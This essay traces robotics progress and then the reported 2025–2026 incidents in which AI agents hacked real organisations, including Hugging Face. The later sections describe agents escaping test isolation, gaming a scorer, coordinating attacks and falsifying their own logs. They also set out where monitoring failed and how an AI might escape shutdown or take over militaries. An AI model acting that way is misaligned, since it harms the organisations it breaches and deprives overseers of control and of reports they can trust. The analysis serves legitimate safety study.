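Companies had collected that one year of robot data in a little under a year. At the same pace, Goldberg pointed out, a robot dataset as big as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years. He was arguing for other sources of data, and the figure would be a poor forecast because data collection has already sped up. By November 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi had trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements, or about 11 years (*ActionCodec2*, 2026).

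The gap also looks less daunting when converted into wages. Recording 100,000 years of movement by remote control would take about 880 million hours of work, or 440,000 people working full-time for a year. At $20 an hour, that comes to roughly $18 billion, not counting the robots. Large technology companies could afford this. But a robot would learn very little if everyone recorded the same task. π0.7 did much worse on new tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data than when they removed a random fifth.

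Other data sources are larger but incomplete. In October 2026, the company Nature Will (2026) said it had trained a model for robot hands on more than a million hours of data recorded from people's own viewpoint. The claim is unverified.

| Source of data | Approximate amount, in years | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images behind a leading language model | 100,000 | Any record of movement |
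| All of YouTube | 35,000 | Motor commands and exact positions in three dimensions |
| Nature Will's recordings of people | 114 | Commands for a robot's motors |
| Ambi's package-sorting robots | 22 | Variety of tasks |
| Xiaomi's robot recordings | 11 | Quantity |
| Largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 | 1 | Quantity |

Simulation can produce unlimited data, and it works very well for some skills. Most modern humanoids learned to walk in simulation, said Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, in a discussion published by AIhub (2026). At RoboCup 2026, the international robot football competition, 55 teams entered humanoids, and the robots fell over less than in the past.

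Simulators model friction and contact too crudely to teach robots to handle objects as well as they teach them to balance. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Speakers at a December 2025 conference made a similar contrast between robots' backflips, which look difficult, and fetching a glass of water, which doesn't (Fortune, 2025). Moravec's paradox thus recurs within robotics. The evolutionary-age argument explains this case badly, because balance is an older skill than using one's hands, and the availability of good simulated data explains it better.

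Goldberg's preferred solution is to put robots to work on narrow jobs and let them collect data as they go. Ambi gathered its 22 years of data in four years, while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. It then used the data to teach them to stack packages. This method is biased towards tasks that companies will already pay a clumsy robot to do.

### Brooks's case for touch

Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argued in September 2025 that companies were collecting the wrong data. He mainly criticised Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoids on video of people using their hands. Video doesn't record what the person feels, and Brooks thinks people depend on touch far more than they realise. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden where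 a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

Robot makers often reply that speech recognition, image recognition and language models improved enormously once developers let them learn from large amounts of raw data. Brooks denies that the data was raw. Developers first processed the sound for speech recognisers with techniques from telephone engineering, which had already established which parts of a voice a listener needs. The layout of image-recognition networks copied features of the visual system of cats and monkeys. In each case, people had long experience of recording and transmitting the signal. No comparable technology exists for recording touch and playing it back.

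He also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of thing. Their training usually teaches them which action to take for the current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

Brooks's essay had cited a list of household tasks by Benjie Holson, a colleague at his robot company, as examples of what robots couldn't do. Holson had presented the list in IEEE Spectrum as a "Humanoid Olympics" that would require new techniques. Three months after Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence published a partial answer, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company reported further training its existing model on the tasks, with under nine hours of new recordings for most of them. Its robots turned a key in a lock, spread peanut butter, washed a greasy pan and turned a sock inside out.

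Robots without force sensors completed 11 of the 15 tasks, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible" with cameras and simple grippers. A wrist camera can show the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the model can estimate the force from that.

This is good evidence against the claim that these tasks need touch, but weaker evidence against Brooks's forecast. The robots succeeded only 52% of the time on average, so they could do the tasks but not dependably. The woman with numb fingers could also still light a match, only slowly and with many failed attempts. The robots were also arms with two-fingered grippers, and they learned mainly from remote control, which records the motor commands that a video of a person leaves out. A study that Physical Intelligence published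 the same month responds more directly to Brooks on video. It reported that robots begin to benefit from videos of people as their models get larger.

Physical Intelligence also gave the same extra training to a model that had learned from pictures and text but not from robots, and it completed none of the tasks. The company concluded that Moravec's paradox comes from a shortage of data about movement, and that a model with broad experience of robots can learn each new task with little extra training. Two of its researchers, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robots have been held back by a lack of intelligence, not by their hardware.

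Hands are the best reason to doubt this. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. Some newer hands can move in as many ways as a human hand, and some robot fingertips have thousands of touch sensors. But according to Steve Newman's *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), no hand combines human flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability, and the tiny sensors can't withstand heavy use. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots and the firms he criticises need investors to believe in their own robots.

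### Videos, pilots and working robots

Newman, a technology writer, advises people to ignore demonstration videos. A company may have filmed one success in a hundred attempts, prepared the room to avoid whatever the robot can't handle, or edited out pauses and mistakes. The public can't check, because people can't try the robots themselves as they can ChatGPT. He suggests asking which difficulties a video leaves out. A robot that folds shirts on a clear table hasn't had to find the shirt in a crowded room, work out where its owner keeps shirts, or react to a child running past.

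Competitions are harder to stage-manage. Newman saw impressive feats in videos of the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in China, but also many spectacular failures. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, thought the practical events were a better test than the sports because they exposed robots to a cable at the wrong angle, a package that shifted or an object slightly out of reach. He thinks the hardest part for a robot is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next, which screen-using agents also do badly.

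Sales of humanoid robots have grown quickly. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and should ship around 82,000 in 2026. But sales don't show how many robots are at work, because researchers and startups buy many of the cheaper ones, such as the G1 from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, to experiment on. Biswas said in November 2026 that a humanoid was rarely the best solution to a practical problem. Most of the roughly five million robots in factories repeat a single task, such as spraying paint.

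Figures for general-purpose robots doing paid work are much smaller. In June 2026 Robot.com, a delivery-robot company that works with Physical Intelligence, had nearly 40 wheeled humanoids with about a dozen customers, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). The robots pack orders, load boxes and tidy counters.

A laundry robot using Physical Intelligence's model ran by itself 92% of the time at a dry cleaner's, according to company figures in RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, a person would have to help for about 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. Another partner, which packs warehouse orders, told Physical Intelligence that success rates had risen with each new model, but it still had staff who stepped in remotely.

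Robotaxis have come further. By Waymo's count, its fleet had about 2,500 driverless cars in late 2025, and they carry paying passengers. The cars also rely on people who guide them remotely when they encounter something unfamiliar. Driving is easier for a machine than housework in one respect, because a car is supposed to avoid touching other objects.

Small error rates matter more for robots than for most software, because a robot can't undo a mistake like breaking a plate. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability would make 100 daily mistakes. Those mistakes could be expensive in a factory and could kill someone in a hospital.

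Walking makes heavy robots more dangerous because they have to move their legs quickly and forcefully to stay upright, and if they lose power they fall on whatever is beneath them. Scientific American reports that Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Holson would rather see arms on a wheeled base, which is much easier to make safe, but most wheeled robots can't climb stairs or step over clutter.

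### Slow by nature, or waiting for a jump?

Robotics has no good counterpart to the OSWorld scores, which rose from 12% to 86% in a little over two years. Each company chooses its own tasks, robots and rooms, and nobody can copy a kitchen as exactly as a spreadsheet. Holson's list is probably the nearest thing. He expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, but robots did most of the list in three months, so robots have also surprised the people who set the tests. However, people could use a new screen agent for their own chores within months of its release, while most of the new robots are still in pilot projects.

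Brooks thinks physical machines inherently improve slowly. In remarks that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, he contrasts them with computer chips, which improved exponentially for decades. A robot needs a certain strength to lift what a person lifts, but he guesses that today's machines might be four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four.

This argument is about the price of robot bodies, and the software that controls them can improve much faster. Computer vision improved abruptly in 2012 because researchers combined old ideas with fast chips and a large collection of labelled photographs. Robot developers have the ideas and the chips, but not yet enough data. If they are right that data is the main shortage, robots could improve in a similar way once someone collects enough of it. Walking may already have done so, since simulators can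 supply the data.

Understanding AI compares RT-2 in 2023 to GPT-3 in 2020, whose potential was clear to specialists long before its successors became reliable agents around 2025. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* likewise calls robot AI very limited today but says this could conceivably change very quickly. The comparison with GPT-3 is suggestive at best, because GPT-3's developers already had an internet full of text to train on.

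Even after a jump, dependable products could take years. Holson recalls that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. He warns that the robots that did his tasks might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different, and he estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data.

Skills may at least spread faster than before. On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence and its competitor Generalist invited other companies to apply for online access to their best models, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a scheme in which a robot maker uploads recordings of its task, and Physical Intelligence trains a version of its model on them and runs it on its own computers. An existing robot could then gain a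 new skill without any change to its body. But even if robots suddenly became skilled, manufacturers would still have to build millions of them before machines could do much of the world's physical work.

### What people expect, and by when

Forecasts for robots seem to conflict more than they do, because the people making them have different events in mind.

| Who | When | Forecast | What would count |
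|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to robot makers | March 2025 | A few years, fewer than five | Solving the problem of humanoids, without a precise definition |
| Goldberg | August 2025 | Eventually, with no date | General-purpose robots are common |
| Brooks | September 2025 | More than ten years | The first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity |
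| Holson | After the results of December 2025 | At least six years | Home robots |
| Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind | Reported in November 2026 | Five to ten years | Robots in people's daily lives |

Brooks also expects there to be plenty of machines called humanoids in fifteen years. But he predicts that the successful ones will have wheels and several arms, and that people will mostly have forgotten today's models (Fortune, 2025).

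Two of these forecasts have become shorter. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. Tan says that three years ago he would have answered "probably not in my lifetime", and two years ago "maybe 10 years". Ten years then would be eight years now, so most of his latest revision is just the passing of time. His earlier change was much larger, and it came as models like RT-2 were appearing.

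Tan's forecast could come true without contradicting Brooks, because wheeled robots that carry laundry around a care home would be part of daily life without being dexterous humanoids. None of the dated forecasts concerns full physical competence, which would include repairing a power line or running a chip factory without human hands. By any of these accounts, that would come later.

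## 2025 to 2026: The first serious harms by AI agents came through computer networks

Most general-purpose robots were still in pilot projects when AI agents began breaking into real organisations. The agents did this through computer networks, using skills they had learned largely from published code. So far they have caused much less damage than ordinary cybercrime. People were alarmed because the agents did nearly all the work themselves, and in most cases nobody had asked them to break in.

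### Espionage with people in charge

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude models. It concluded in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. The law firm Paul Weiss lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of other decisions. Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers, such as reporting login details that didn't work. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims, informed the authorities and added new ways of detecting such use.

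The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, which outsiders can't check without the transcripts, and it measures the share of effort, not of decisions. People recruited the AI in this case, whereas in takeover stories an AI recruits people for the steps it can't do. The case is good evidence that a model had the skills for most of a break-in, but it is not evidence about what a model would do unprompted.

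### Seven hundred agents and an impossible exam

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack on it grew out of OpenAI's tests of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program with a known weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public ones to see what they were capable of. On 8 July 2026 it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

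Part of the exam was impossible or nearly impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up. Some found a way to leave messages on an internal OpenAI service, and others found them and replied. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among the 198 that the models had never solved.

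OpenAI let three outsiders study the transcripts on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active.

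The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They did not need to steal the answers, because within hours they had worked out how to produce a flag for any task. But they had inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether an agent had got its flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

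Between 10 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. The agents then turned back towards OpenAI and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

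The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, over 90% quickly joined in anyway. A few refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." In another exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code but ran it after a different agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

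The agents were very good at getting each other to help, but hardly tried to influence people. While they were breaking into a company's servers, one proposed a polite email asking a dataset's owner for access, and another rejected the idea as social engineering, which means getting into a system by manipulating a person. That restraint may not be general. In August the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of models trying social engineering, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

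### What companies found when they looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, a total of 141,006 runs (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*). Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day had identified three real organisations that Claude models had broken into, the earliest in April. Two of the three hadn't noticed the break-ins (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*).

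In these cases, unlike in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had told the models that their targets were fictional, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model got into unrelated accounts and then stopped. Anthropic later added a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information. The first three look more like exercises that reached real targets by mistake than like escapes, but a model that stops when the target looks real is clearly safer than one that continues.

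OpenAI found many more cases, and by 26 September it had told over 100 organisations that its agents had overstepped on their websites, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. Four were Australian government bodies, and one of the cases concerned Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack (complaint summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) adds that the access involved databases containing health information. That could mean patients' records or hospital statistics, and access to patients' records would be far more serious.

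| When | Whose agents | What they did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic, reviewing old transcripts |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Accessed non-public Australian government data, California alleges | OpenAI, which later notified the bodies |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI itself | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
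| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Went beyond their instructions on US Department of Education and Securities and Exchange Commission sites | OpenAI and the evaluator Transluce |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | Got out of an isolated training environment and contacted an outside chatbot | OpenAI, within minutes |
| 20 October 2026 | Trajectory Labs, a research company | Probed the website of Epoch AI, which runs a mathematics benchmark | Epoch AI |
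| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but never ran them | OpenAI |

The October case involved people outside the company that made the model. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Trajectory Labs asked about 40 agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them never to give up. The agents looked for administrators' passwords and posed as Epoch staff. Epoch opened a message line for the agents to contact its employees, and received 487 messages in three hours. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this. The people who gave those instructions bear much of the blame, but plenty of users will give agents careless instructions.

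The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. These counts also rise when journalists and companies pay more attention, so they are a poor guide to how quickly the danger is growing.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute has a better measure because it gives successive models the same task, an attack on a simulated company network. The attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

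OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps with a limit of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8 steps with the same limit and about 16 with a limit of 100 million. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished soon afterwards, and in May the institute reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

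The institute also tests models on a seven-step attack against simulated industrial control equipment, the kind of software that runs pumps and valves. Earlier models made almost no progress on it, but the same later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. An AI without a body could use this kind of attack to cause physical damage without human help.

Neither simulation has anyone defending the network, and neither penalizes an agent for setting off alarms. So the results show that models can take over weakly defended systems, but they don't show that models could take over a bank's. Hugging Face was a real company with a security team, but its AI platform processes files from strangers all day.

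### Whether robots have done anything comparable

Physical harm came first by decades if any injury by a machine counts. An industrial robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, in 1979. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and in 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a woman along the road after another car threw her into the taxi's path. Drones that steer themselves towards a target have killed people in Ukraine, though people launched them for that purpose.

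These machines all differ from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The car and the taxi failed at driving, whereas the agents competently did something nobody wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the recent events as a significant loss of control and said in November 2026 that "so far they're occurring in cyberspace". When competent agents have done harm that nobody wanted, it has come in the order that Moravec's paradox suggests.

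Robots have had far fewer opportunities to misbehave, though. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of tests, far more than the number of general-purpose robots doing paid work worldwide. Most of those robots also do a few set tasks under supervision, with little room to pursue a goal by unexpected means. We would therefore expect a lack of robot incidents even if the models controlling robots were just as likely to misbehave. The lack of incidents is good evidence that digital danger came first, but it is not evidence that robots are safe.

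### The theory of warning shots

This order might help people. If an AI can do harm through networks years before it can do harm with machines of its own, its early misbehaviour will damage databases and websites, which people can repair. People would then have real evidence of the larger danger, and time to act on it, while they still ran the power stations and could switch the computers off.

The theory holds only if people see the event, connect it to AI, and find it alarming rather than just embarrassing for one company. The event also has to come early enough for a response to matter, and somebody then has to act.

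Visibility was the weakest of these in 2026. OpenAI's timeline dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't understand its significance. California alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that OpenAI assumed the activity was part of the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several missed signs. OpenAI had two months of smaller warnings before the large incident, but they didn't prevent it.

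By mid-November OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents, but California says the company told state investigators of more than 80. No court has tested that claim, and the figure is not a count of successful attacks. Still, outsiders can't learn from incidents that companies don't disclose. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

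Attribution was hard even for OpenAI, the company responsible. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection four days later, when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. People can also blame AI wrongly. In November, after outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, the American homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. A few more false alarms like that would make a real attack easier to dismiss.

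### Rogue AI or careless testing

Several experts thought the Hugging Face attack revealed more about OpenAI's security than about AI. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," Vishal Misra told the AP. He called the isolation of the test environment extremely lax and said the agents had communicated because training rewarded them for it. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called it negligence. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

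OpenAI's findings support much of this. The company already used software to check models' written reasoning for misbehaviour on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and software used with ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100.

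But Misra's point isn't very reassuring given how the training worked. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating. Its staff had not meant to teach either. Christiano described this problem in 2019, in which an agent does exactly what its training rewarded but the developers don't know what they rewarded. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the breach a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security.

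The two explanations suggest different remedies. Engineers know how to fix careless isolation. But if the cause was what the models had learned, stronger isolation would only delay further escapes, because the tendency would remain and more capable models would be harder to contain. The escape of 20 September is some evidence for the second explanation, because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. It is also evidence that defences help, since OpenAI noticed it within minutes, whereas in July it took nine days from the first use of Hugging Face credentials.

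The careless-testing explanation strengthened the response among companies that use agents, because it gave them something definite to do. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several American banks have cut what their internal agents can reach, limited how long they can run and prepared to shut them down. In Washington, however, the same explanation makes it easier to treat the attack as one company's mistake.

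### What people did about it

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. In late September it paused again, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It said it would resume only when "confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). California alleges that the second pause lasted five days.

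OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, to have more time to meet its safety criteria. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, weeks later. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), Anthropic postponed a stage of training too, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Neither company has committed to such a limit.

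In August, OpenAI had told staff to halt an activity after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. California alleges that the training run of 20 September continued for another two hours. If that is right, either the alert didn't count as severe or the rule failed in its first serious test.

Staff at the AI companies were among the most alarmed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and his colleague Evan Hubinger replied publicly that he thought the chance was above 10% within a decade. Staff at these companies are best placed to judge the incidents, but many of them held such views long before July, so their alarm doesn't reliably show what people learned from the incidents.

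Governments did less. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on superintelligence, which covers internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) calls it nonbinding. It has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it in November when it agreed to let four outside evaluators examine training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them.

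Trump did agree with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. But he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

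California responded on 16 November by suing OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. It is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation and a court order against unsafe testing. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has. Norway and Finland have proposed international rules that would keep a model off the market if it fails tests of safety and control.

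So far, the warning has changed how a few companies test their models and how some banks use agents, but it has slowed development by weeks at most. Perhaps we should expect no more from an attack that killed nobody and affected five datasets. The range of attacks that are large enough to frighten people but small enough to survive may be narrow.

### Warnings that come too late

The gap between digital and physical danger might also be too short to be useful. The attack on Hugging Face came eight weeks after OpenAI's first unintended message board, and a state sued eighteen weeks after that. Over 20 months, models went from completing fewer than two of the 32 steps in the UK institute's exercise to completing all of them. Legislatures rarely pass a new kind of law in less than a year or two, so a warning of only a few months might give the companies time to respond but hardly anyone else.

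A digital event could also be irreversible in itself. If agents copied a model onto computers outside its developer's control, switching off the developer's servers would no longer stop it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, described an agent that rents its own hardware, so that "there's no one to turn you off". John Thickstun, who doubts that agents could get enough computing power, said he would worry more if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. Amodei's warning about the internet, a danger he put at six to twelve months away, assumes agents will get past such limits.

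The next incident may also be harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people. But people also use these transcripts to investigate incidents, and the July investigation depended on them being mostly true.

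## 2026: Does an AI catastrophe have to wait for robots?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that people owned, powered and could switch off. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, accepts that such incidents are serious but doubts that they are early steps towards AI overthrowing governments by force. Many sceptics now accept the digital danger but think that something in the physical world would prevent it from leading to a takeover. The strictest version of this view is that a takeover would require robots.

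### An AI that can't replace its workers

The strongest argument for the robot requirement is about maintenance. AI runs on chips that wear out, in buildings that need electricity and cooling. Making chips takes pure silicon, special gases and a factory full of machines that only a few companies know how to build, and all of these depend on people who mine, drive, weld and repair. An AI that lost those people would run only until something essential broke. Defenders of the requirement conclude that an AI can't harm people on a large scale without endangering itself, and can't rule them against their will either, because they could stop work.

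Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, calls an AI without this dependence "self-sufficient". If everyone died of a plague, its machines would keep the power stations running, mine quartz, make new chips and go on multiplying. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, debate when such an AI will arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance of it arriving within twenty at less than 10%.

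Lee's reasons are mostly about bodies. He argues that a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth having, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when cut. In about 2020 he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well, but six years later they still hadn't become widespread. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from one humanoid robot as capable as a person to the hundreds of millions that an economy would need.

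He also thinks the remaining work is scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile. Much of the knowledge needed for the work isn't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on such knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

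George Hotz, whose company makes a driver-assistance device about as complex as a phone, draws on his manufacturing experience in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). He describes suppliers who send the wrong part, components that fail after twenty minutes and a boat from China that takes three weeks however clever the customer is, and concludes, "You cannot take over the world with tokens." In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Shahin Kaveh (2026) criticises writers about extinction for treating the world as a chessboard, where a stronger player is sure to find some way to win. He argues that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that an AI couldn't hide the preparations for a worldwide attack.

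These are good reasons to doubt that robot factories could grow as fast as they do in AI 2027. But they apply to an AI that has to build its own supply chain. An AI that gained control of the existing one would get the boats, mines and chip factories along with the crews who already know how to run them.

### Soldiers, helicopters and floppy disks

Gaining that control seems to require force. Steckler describes several ways an AI might get it. It could seize existing military weapons, particularly drones that armies have handed over to AI. It could make its own weapons, in automated factories or with human workers. Or it could persuade, threaten or blackmail political and military leaders into ordering their forces to stand down.

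Steckler, a former company commander in the American military, thinks armies will be slow to put anything worth seizing under AI control. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate and secure most of the military's equipment, which isn't connected to the internet. His company had about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and he writes that AI agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled almost none of it. Even the "AI-enabled" drones in use today mostly have pilots, and somebody has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

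The American military also modernises slowly. Some of its cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, thirty years after machine guns had made them obsolete, and its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. But these examples are mostly from peacetime, and armies at war can change faster. Ukraine was buying hobby drones in 2022 and making more than a million drones a year by 2024. People still piloted most of them, so Ukraine shows that an army can change its weapons quickly but not that it will hand them over to AI.

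Steckler's evidence about equipment matters less if an AI works through commanders. The crew of a helicopter with no internet connection still follows orders, and those orders are based on intelligence that comes through computers. The AI in AI 2027 manipulates two armies this way.

He also argues that takeover stories need many unlikely events to happen together, even if no single obstacle is insurmountable. The arithmetic supports him for any one story. If a plan has five steps and each has a 60% chance of succeeding, the whole plan has a chance of 0.6^5, or about 8%. But an AI might have several plans. With three independent plans of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is

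1 − (1 − 0.08)^3 ≈ 22%

In practice the plans wouldn't be independent, because they all depend on an AI wanting power and people being careless, so the true figure would be lower than 22%. Carlsmith argued in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and by many different paths. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to try would face a much more complicated choice.

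### Teenagers and house cats

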